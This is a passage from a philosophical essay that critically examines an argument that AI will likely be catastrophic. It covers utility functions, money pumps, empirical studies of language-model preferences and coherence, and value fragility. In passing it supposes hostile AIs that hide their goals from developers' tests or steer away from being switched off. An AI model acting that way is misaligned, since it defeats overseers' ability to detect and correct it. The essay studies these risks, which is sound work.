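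Line 5 would be reasonable if "unreliable" meant "random", so that the developers' intentions had no effect on which utility function the AI got. (It would also have to be clear what "most" means for an infinite set of possible functions.) We can call a process *undirected* if it produces hostile utility functions at least as often as they occur among the possible ones. If 90% of possible functions are hostile, an undirected process will produce a hostile one at least 90% of the time. Replacing "unreliable" with "undirected" makes line 5 true by definition.

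Erhardt would then have to show that gradient descent is undirected, but lines 14–16 are evidence against this. He argues there that natural selection favoured spreading genes but gave humans proxy goals. A proxy matches the intended goal in the cases checked, even if it differs in others. Hunger, for example, kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children. A goal chosen at random from all possible goals would almost never be so useful. If natural selection is a good guide to gradient descent, we should expect gradient descent to produce goals related to the intended ones.

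So Erhardt has a dilemma. If "unreliable" means that a process often misses the intended goal, the evolutionary comparison supports line 8 but line 5 is false as a general rule. If it means that the process is undirected, line 5 is true but the comparison doesn't support line 8.

A defender could say that near misses are also deadly once a powerful agent pursues them, and that may be true. But then the share of *all* possible utility functions that is hostile no longer matters, because gradient descent would be selecting from a much smaller group. To repair line 4, the defender would have to argue that most of the utility functions training is likely to produce are hostile in the strong sense.

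The step from natural selection to gradient descent is also invalid, as Erhardt suspected when he called it an argument from analogy. Whales are similar to fish in shape and in where they live, and fish breathe with gills, but whales don't. An analogy is only useful if the two things are similar in the respect that matters. The smallest repair is to name that respect in a premise, for instance:

*Any process that shapes an agent by rewarding what it does, without checking what it wants, is unreliable at giving it the intended goal.*

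If gradient descent is a process of this kind, line 16 now follows. But the new premise is a generalisation, and Erhardt supports it with only one case, natural selection.

### From unreliable processes to gradient descent

Line 6 can mean either that every unreliable process will most likely give an AI a hostile utility function, or that unreliable processes on the whole will most likely do so, with some exceptions.

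If Erhardt means every process, line 9 follows because developers will use gradient descent and gradient descent is unreliable. But a single unreliable process that usually produced harmless goals would refute line 6.

If he allows exceptions, line 9 doesn't follow, because gradient descent might be one of them. Suppose there are ten unreliable ways to train an AI. Nine produce a hostile utility function 95% of the time, and the tenth, gradient descent, does so 5% of the time. A developer who picked one at random would get a hostile utility function (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 86% of the time. Line 6 would be true on the whole, but developers who always used gradient descent would get a hostile utility function only 5% of the time.

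Line 6 might still serve as a starting estimate for someone who knows only that gradient descent is unreliable, but everyone who works with it knows more than that. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, watch what the network does, and train it again if they dislike the result. All of this is relevant to what goals the AI will have, and it might make a hostile AI more or less likely.

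The inference holds if we add the premise that gradient descent is no better at avoiding hostile utility functions than unreliable processes are on the whole. Adding it shows that the argument depends on a comparison Erhardt hasn't made.

### What the argument leaves out

Even with these repairs, Erhardt's argument would not establish doom. In line 9 he concludes that AI will most likely have a hostile utility function, but he doesn't claim that this AI will be powerful. Goldstein points out that systems much weaker than humans would pose little risk even if their goals conflicted with ours.

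Adding that some AI will be powerful one day is also not enough, because the powerful AI and the hostile AI might be different systems. Line 9 could mean that a typical AI will be hostile, or only that at least one will. The second claim is much easier to establish. If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the other AIs would probably not be hostile, and they might help people contain the one that was.

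The argument also lacks a premise that people will fail to detect and correct a hostile AI. Suppose that 90% of newly trained AIs are hostile, and that developers use a test that catches 99% of the hostile ones and passes all the others. Out of every 1,000 AIs, 9 hostile ones and 100 harmless ones would pass, so only about 8% of released AIs would be hostile. A test that good may be impossible, particularly for an AI that understands the test and hides its goal, but Erhardt needs to state that as a premise.

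Line 1 has a similar gap, because a powerful AI won't always get its way. If two equally powerful AIs had opposite utility functions, line 1 would imply that the world moves a long way in both directions at once. The line is more plausible if we add the condition that nobody with comparable power opposes the AI.

With lines 2 and 3 deleted and "hostile" used in its strong sense, the missing lines could read as follows:

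17. At least one AI that developers train with gradient descent will be powerful enough to take the resources that human values need.
18. That AI will most likely have a hostile utility function.
19. Nobody will correct the AI, or successfully oppose it, before it has done what its utility function favours.
20. Therefore the world will most likely become catastrophically bad by human values.

Line 18 applies line 9 to the particular AI that matters, and the earlier lines support it only if their faults are repaired. Line 20 also requires the other premises to be fairly certain. If line 17 has a probability of 0.8, the hostile utility function in line 18 has a probability of 0.8 given line 17, and line 19 has a probability of 0.8 given both, then the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which only just qualifies as "most likely".

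## Does a trained AI have a utility function?

In line 7 of his argument, Erhardt claims that developers will use gradient descent to give AIs their utility functions, and he assumes that a trained AI has one. Training uses a score, but the score is part of the training procedure, and nobody writes a list of outcomes and their values into the finished network. The network might still behave as if it had such a list, and many writers on AI risk have thought that a capable enough AI would have to. Their reasons are a theorem about preferences and an argument about losing money.

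### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied agents that choose between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences obey four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists as follows:

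- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when each is only one possible prize in otherwise identical lotteries. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
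- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and keep Y when that chance is low enough.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences obey these axioms if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. To find the numbers, we can assign 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then offer the agent a choice between a middling outcome and a lottery between the best and worst. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery has a 60% chance of the best outcome, the middling outcome gets 0.6 × 10 = 6. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice of fixed points on a thermometer.

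The theorem does not show that any agent obeys the axioms. Similarly, geometry proves that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, but you have to measure a particular triangle to find out whether it has two equal sides. To apply the theorem to a trained AI, you need a separate reason to think that the AI's preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous.

### Losing money in a circle

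The usual reason is that agents that break the axioms can lose things they value and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 coins. A trader offers C for A and one coin, then B for C and one coin, then A for B and one coin. The agent accepts each time and ends up with A and 97 coins. After 33 such rounds, it has A and one coin.

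Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must obey expected utility theory. The agents in his cases pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they know in advance which choices they will face.

Yudkowsky used the same kind of case to make a prediction about AI. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for the online reference work Arbital, he argued that strong and general enough optimisation should remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an easily computed alternative. For example, an AI with a jumble of shifting desires might notice that it had spent resources going round in a circle and modify itself, or its programmers might notice and correct it. He concluded only that a sufficiently optimised AI should look coherent *to us*, meaning that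 we could not say in advance where it would violate the axioms.

Thornley sets out the general argument in roughly this form:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
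3. Therefore we can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Strictly, this argument is invalid, because an agent can be liable to do something without ever doing it. A person with no immunity to a tropical disease is liable to catch it, but she never will if she spends her whole life in Norway. The smallest repair is to strengthen the second premise to say that advanced agents will not even be *liable* to follow dominated strategies. The argument is then valid, but critics have attacked both premises.

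### Avoiding the loss without a utility function

Thornley denies the first premise. He finds that none of the theorems people usually cite for it implies it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

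Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

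No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would imply a preference she doesn't have. If the egg and the album had the same number, the egg with a dollar would have a higher number than the album, so she would prefer the egg with a dollar. If the egg and the album had different numbers, she would already prefer the one with the higher number.

A trader might seem able to exploit the gap. She begins with the egg and a dollar. He offers her the album for both, and she may accept, because she has no preference either way. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too, which would leave her with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

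But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone. She loses nothing by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead, it also never has to act against its preferences.

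The result also matters for the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. A commenter on his essay gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that expected utility maximisation requires much more than an absence of cycles. The commenter agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish a risk from AI, because one also has to argue that the AI will be goal-directed.

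A defender can answer that, from the outside, Thornley's careful trader looks like someone who has made up her mind. Once she has taken the album, she behaves as if it were worth at least as much as the egg and the dollar. This is fair for any single run of choices. But if she had been offered things in a different order, her choices could have produced the opposite ranking, so no fixed utility function would have let us predict them beforehand.

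### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Adam Bales and colleagues mention in their survey that the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is less direct than simple versions of the argument assume. Bales has developed this objection in his own work, where he points out that continuity lacks a true money pump even if the other axioms have one. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to escape a 1% or a 0.001% risk. That may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't guaranteed to lose.

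Bales mainly disputes the second premise. An agent loses nothing by being exploitable in situations that never arise. To exploit its preferences, someone would have to know them, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person could probably also use lies or threats, which work just as well against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Perfect coherence is also impractical, because no realistic computer could calculate expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world. Effort spent on removing inconsistencies could instead go into making the AI better at something else.

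For comparison, a company board of three directors who vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each director has a consistent ranking. Many firms let their boards vote this way despite fierce competition. Either the cycles rarely harm these firms, or the advantages of voting outweigh the harm.

These objections don't show that advanced AI will be wildly inconsistent. An AI that kept handing over money for nothing would make a poor product, and its developers would fix it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, at least in an AI that is already somewhat goal-directed. Bales would also accept some pressure in that direction. But the objections do show that optimisation would remove the inconsistencies that hurt performance long before it removed all of them, so the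 argument doesn't justify assuming an exact utility function.

### Everything maximises something

We can show more easily that an AI has a utility function, but the argument would apply equally to a stone. It assigns numbers to entire histories, including everything the agent does along the way. For the agent that went from A to C to B to A and lost three coins, we assign 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. By this measure, the agent did as well as it possibly could. We can do the same for a stone by assigning 1 to the history in which it lies where it is.

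So every object maximises some utility function over histories, and we learn nothing about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it does so. This is the triviality problem. If Erhardt's "utility function" could be of this kind, his line 7 would be true of any AI, but line 1 would no longer be alarming, because even a stone lying still moves the world "towards" the history that its function ranks highest.

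The doom argument requires an AI's utility function to depend on states of the world, such as how many paperclips there are or whether humans are alive, and not on the steps that led to them. The function must also be stable, so that the AI prefers the same states from day to day and however they are described. If we know an AI has stable preferences of this kind, we can predict that it will go round an obstacle or use a new tool when that leads to a state it prefers.

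Once we restrict utility functions in this way, the premise is no longer trivially true. The money pump also depends on the restriction, because losing three coins makes the agent worse off only if it cares about coins and not about enjoying the trades. We have to examine real AI systems to find out whether they have stable preferences over states of the world.

### Measuring preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to do this for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model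 would choose one outcome over another.

They then looked for numbers that would explain those probabilities. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If no averages and variances fit the model's choices well, those choices do not reflect a single ranking.

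The fit improved as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also drew outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles like the one in the money pump. An agent that decided every comparison by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns of answers, or 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

They ran further tests on gambles, with similar results. The larger a model was, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the utilities measured earlier. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

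These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a language model's preferences are just noise, but they fall far short of showing that a utility function governs its actions. A model that names a painting to save is only stating a choice, and even in stated choices the largest models may have passed over their supposed favourite in more than a third of cases.

Framing is a more serious difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that answers can vary with context and the order of the options, so they average the answers. But the average can be stable even if the individual answers vary. Averaged over both orders, a model that always chooses the first option would pick each outcome half the time and look indifferent, although its answers don't depend on the outcomes at all. A real AI encounters a situation under one description at a time, and how it acts will depend on its answer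 to that description.

"Utility Engineering" estimates, from many comparisons between numbers of lives in different countries, that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper adds that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. It treats the calculated figure as revealing a hidden value, but one could equally say that the model answers the two kinds of question differently and has no settled view about the value of lives.

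The experiment also can't easily distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To do so, researchers would have to find pairs of options between which an AI model was evenly divided, slightly improve one option, and check whether the model then preferred it. In the fitted statistical model, a large variance could reflect either random noise or a preferential gap that persists after a small improvement.

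One of their findings even counts against coherence over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that GPT-4o's valuations of delayed money closely fit a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of months it must wait. It would take $100 today over $150 in a month, because it values the later sum at only 150/2 = $75. But it would choose $150 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve, because 150/14 is about $10.70 and 100/13 about $7.70. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will change its mind, and a trader could charge it for both decisions. Humans discount the future in much the same way, so an agent can evidently have this kind of inconsistency and still be dangerous.

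### Measuring incoherence

Preferences are one thing, and acting on them through a long task is another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things at random. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its average answer is right, but it has a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the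 second.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models of different sizes on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was noticeably more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer.

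Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over a long series of actions. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

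Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the system's answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though the larger model has half the variance and less than a third of the total error.

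The study also measures mistakes relative to a correct answer, which gives little evidence about what a system prefers. A chess player who blunders at random, for example, is still trying to win. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for hidden goals and that their tasks had well-specified targets. They worry that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to account for most of its errors as it became more capable. Erhardt has this case in mind, and the experiments do not settle whether it would happen.

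They remark that, among all possible systems that change over time, only a vanishingly small fraction exactly optimise a fixed objective. This is true, but developers don't choose systems at random, and a system that comes close to optimising can be just as effective as an exact optimiser.

The two studies are compatible. A model can rank outcomes consistently in pairwise comparisons and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task. Both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so their absolute figures matter less than their designs. Long tasks are the more important test for the doom argument, because taking over the world would require sustained action.

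### A weaker premise

The doom argument can do without a utility function. All it needs is that the AI steers, which is also roughly how Bensinger understands having a goal. The premise could read:

*At least one powerful AI will steer reliably towards some outcomes. In a wide range of circumstances it will act so as to bring them about, and if something blocks one way of doing so, it will usually find another.*

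An AI could satisfy this and violate all four axioms. It might have a preferential gap between a world full of paperclips and a world full of staples, so that adding a few staples would not make it prefer the second, and still steer away from any world in which people had switched it off. It might also prefer factory A to factory B, B to C, and C to A, but prefer all three to farmland. Despite this cycle, it could still replace farmland that people needed with factories.

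The premise is also better supported than the claim that a trained AI has a utility function, insofar as that claim rests on the coherence argument. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's view that systems which pursue goals competently are very useful for complex tasks. Developers may therefore build in goal pursuit deliberately, or it may emerge when they train a system to do such tasks well. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, and argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this sort. He may be right that they can, but the premise requires only one powerful AI that pursues goals, so a critic would have to argue that nobody will build one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the coherence argument but still thinks it likely that people will choose to create increasingly agentic systems, because they could do so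 much valuable work.

The findings of Hägele and colleagues bear on the word "reliably". Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins it. The plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of ruin at each step falls to 0.1% and the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers to the same question reduced variance as theory predicts, though they note that an agent in the real world often can't go back and try again. An AI that couldn't correct its mistakes would be bad at carrying out a long hostile plan, but it would be equally bad at the long projects developers want AI to do, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem.

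The weaker premise does need supplementing, because an AI that steers towards winning its current chess game satisfies it. The argument also needs the premise that the outcomes concern the wider world and the longer term. A language model that books flights for one user and debugs software for the next may reliably steer towards what each user asks for without favouring any outcome of its own across tasks. The argument would need a reason to think that something in the model's behaviour stays fixed when its instructions change.

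The change also affects line 4, Erhardt's claim that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. If an AI might have gaps and cycles in its preferences, it might not have any of the utility functions he is counting. He would instead have to show that most of the outcomes an AI could steer towards are hostile to human values.

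## Are most possible utility functions hostile to human values?

In line 4, Erhardt claims that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. He needs the strong sense of "hostile", in which a powerful agent pursuing the function would leave the world catastrophically bad. But there are infinitely many utility functions, so we first have to know what "most" means.

### Counting an infinite set

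In a finite set, "most" means more than half. Most playing cards aren't hearts, because 39 of the 52 belong to other suits. Counting this way fails for infinite sets. If we list the whole numbers in the usual order, one in ten is a multiple of ten. But we could list nine multiples of ten, then one other number, then the next nine multiples, and so on forever. Every whole number would still appear exactly once, but nine in ten would be multiples of ten.

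We need a *measure* to say what share of utility functions is hostile. A measure is a rule that gives each set of functions a size, with the set of all functions having size 1. Theorems about how many goals favour seeking power need one too. Different measures can give very different answers.

Suppose the future could turn out in ten ways, and humans would find only one of them acceptable. We create a utility function by drawing a random number for each outcome from the same range. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest number, so the acceptable outcome gets it one time in ten. An agent that could bring about whatever it ranked highest would bring about an unacceptable future 90% of the time.

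Now suppose people could live well under nine different constitutions, and we list each as a separate outcome instead of grouping them as one acceptable outcome. Nine of the eighteen outcomes are now acceptable, so a function drawn in the same way has a 50% chance of peaking at a disastrous one. The chance was 90% before, although nothing about the world or human values has changed. If we had instead left the good outcome whole and divided each bad one into eleven, there would be 99 bad outcomes and one good one, and the chance of disaster would be 99%.

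A defender might answer that physics determines how finely to divide the outcomes. On this view, every possible arrangement of matter counts as a separate outcome, and hardly any of these contain living humans, let alone happy ones. If we assign each arrangement a utility at random, the highest will almost certainly belong to a world without people.

Nearly all the functions drawn this way are noise. Moving one atom could turn the best possible world into one of the worst, and nobody could write such a function down except by listing every arrangement. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is far more orderly. The measure makes line 4 nearly certain, which may be why some readers find it obvious, but only because it gives almost all the weight to functions that no AI will ever have.

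Still, the defender could show that acceptable functions are rare on every sensible measure, without having to find the one correct measure. One reason to think they are rare is that a good future has to meet many conditions at once, and might be worthless if it failed just one.

### Leaving one thing out

Yudkowsky claimed in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

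Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have almost all of our values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single perfect experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this one was possible.

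He claimed that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would. He also left out most of his argument, which he said depended on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. The examples alone show at most that some functions close to human values are disastrous.

Fragility also differs from line 4 because it concerns only the utility functions close to human values, while line 4 concerns all of them. The region of good functions around human values could be large and still fill only a tiny share of the whole space. Developers who aim at human values would care much more about the size of that region than about that share.

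*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which humans give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes they care about. The model describes the world by a number for each attribute, and each number has a lower limit. Increasing any attribute makes the world better if the others stay the same, but it uses more of a limited budget. The robot increases its objective as far as it can.

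The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. Suppose these start at 1 each and the other two at 7, so that utility is 16. The system might pass through the best possible state, in which all four are at 5 and utility is 20, but it would keep going. If no attribute can fall below 0, it finishes with revenue and quality at about 7.1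 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and utility at about 14.

Their second theorem states when the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, however low, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good for humans, ignoring the lower limits on the attributes, must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete objective would eventually push utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

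The philosopher Sven Neth thinks this condition doesn't capture what goes wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), he points out that omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can't exceed 20. If both start at 2, an agent that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty, so value rises slightly from 4. If both start at 3, value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

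Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If nothing could be worse than −100, every state within the budget would be worth at least −100. The condition would then fail, because the set of those states extends forever in some directions. Yet pursuing an incomplete objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level in every state that is best for humans. Maximising the incomplete objective then never gives the best result. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level now, and every achievable state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than the present. Optimisation then eventually leaves us worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

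Neth's second condition is easy to satisfy if the omitted attribute is the number of living humans, because almost everyone would agree that any achievable future with nobody alive is worse than the present. Keeping people alive uses resources, so in this model an agent whose objective ignores people will leave nobody alive if it pursues that objective until it can gain nothing more. This is good support for line 4 for such objectives.

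But it's unclear how many possible objectives give people no weight at all, rather than a little. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same budget, whereas some valuable things might be by-products. One reader, replying to the online essay *On the fragility of values*, noted that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide even though maximising it isn't the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid the harm. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen objective can rise only when human utility rises. People can also keep revising the objective, though this requires a robot that wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than they can react, and doesn't stop them from revising it. Their most pessimistic theorem therefore applies to a single incomplete objective that nobody ever corrects.

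### Almost right almost everywhere

An AI might also value everything that humans value and still get some details wrong. Neth mentions objectives that include all the attributes but weight them incorrectly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and others in which the AI's values are very close to human values.

In one model, researchers train an AI and release it only if its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f. The released AI then optimises the world with some power k. At k = 0, each state of the world keeps its initial probability. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states where g is close to its maximum.

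For example, an optimiser could multiply each state's initial probability by e^(k·g) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If k is 10, the multiplier for a state with a g of 1.0 is about 2.7 times the multiplier for a state with a g of 0.9. If k is 100, it is about 22,000 times as large.

Cross and colleagues call g *catastrophic* for f if

lim (k → ∞) E[f(x)] = inf f

where E[f(x)] is the expected human value after optimisation and inf f is the lowest value of f over all states. This must be true for every set of initial probabilities and every optimiser that fits the description above. They also define a milder version. The function g is *η-catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation always brings expected human value down to η or below, for some η less than the best that humans could have had.

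Their Theorem 4.1 is about a world with a finite number N of states, each of which humans rate from 0 to 1 with a function f and the AI rates from 0 to 1 with a function g. The similarity test guarantees that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose that humans don't rate all states equally and don't rate any state 1. Then a catastrophic g can pass the test if and only if β ≥ 1/N.

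The proof has two cases. If β is less than 1/N, f and g can't differ on even one state, so g is the same as f and can't be catastrophic. If β is at least 1/N, we can make g by copying f and changing only the utility of the state that humans like least to 1. That state now has the highest utility under g, so enough optimisation will bring it about.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains are approaching:

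| Setting of the switches | Human value | Value to a catastrophic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with humans about three of the four states, so it passes any test with a β of 1/4 or more. With ten switches there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The researchers could then exclude every catastrophic function only if they tolerated errors on less than about 0.1% of the states.

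The requirement is less strict if humans rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic function then has to assign wrong values to all of those states and too high a value to a terrible one. If 30 states out of 100 were perfect and f took at least three different values, a catastrophic function would have to assign wrong values to at least 31 states.

In a continuous world, no test of this kind rules out every catastrophic function. Cross and colleagues let states vary smoothly along any number of dimensions and require f and g to vary smoothly too. To pass the test, g must have a probability of less than β of differing from f by more than α. However small α and β are, some catastrophic g passes, because g can match f everywhere except for a very thin spike at f's lowest point.

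They also allow the AI to care about all the attributes humans care about but trade them off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction.

If the set of achievable combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic function of this kind exists if and only if humans would rate some efficient combination at η or lower. A combination is efficient if no achievable combination has more of one attribute without having less of another. This result is milder than the continuous one because the AI at least avoids waste. It can reach the worst state only if the set of achievable combinations has an unusual shape.

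### Existence and frequency

These theorems all show that some functions that pass a test are catastrophic, but not how common such functions are, as Cross and colleagues say. They add that the spiked function in their proof isn't very natural, and that they would expect the most natural functions to be well aligned if the test were strict.

In the railway junction example, suppose the AI assigns the wrong value to one of the four states, chosen at random, and that the wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The AI will prefer the crash only if the mistake concerns the crash (a chance of 1/4) and the wrong value is above 0.9 (a chance of 1/10). The chance of catastrophe is therefore 1/40, or 2.5%, even though a catastrophic utility function exists.

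But with more states, the same assumptions can make disaster likely. Imagine a million states, of which 90% are worthless to humans and the rest are worth between 0.8 and 0.9. The AI is wrong about a random 1% of them, and each mistaken value is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. About 1,000 of its 10,000 mistaken values will be above 0.9, so the state it values most will almost certainly be one it is wrong about. Since the mistakes are random, that state has a 90% chance of being worthless to humans.

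The best argument for fragility I can find in these models is that an optimiser looks for the state with the highest score, and that score may well be an error. But the argument depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. A real AI would probably make similar mistakes about similar states rather than make mistakes at random.

How hard the AI optimises also matters. Cross and colleagues recommend studying *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random among the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If the good states in the world of a million states are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, a system that chose at random from its top 5% would pick a mistaken state only about 3% of the time.

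Cross and colleagues say that calculating the real probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each value function that training might produce. This is the measure problem again. They suggest giving simpler functions higher probabilities, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity, measured by the length of its shortest description, depends on the language used. In a programming language with a one-letter command for "whatever humans value", human values would be very simple. Cross and colleagues therefore think we would need to know more about which descriptions count as short for a particular training process.

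Closeness does protect us if it holds on every state. If f and g never differ by more than 0.05, the AI's favourite state can be at most 0.1 worse for humans than the best one, because the AI can overrate its favourite by at most 0.05 and underrate the best by at most 0.05. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an AI that maximised human utility plus some other function could still create a good world. If the other function can vary by at most one unit, the AI will never sacrifice more than one unit of human utility for it.

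Whether value is fragile depends on what it means for a utility function to be "slightly wrong". Small errors in the utility it assigns to every state are harmless, but a large error on a tiny fraction of states can be fatal. Testing the function on a sample of cases can make large errors rare without ruling them out.

### What a realistic model would need

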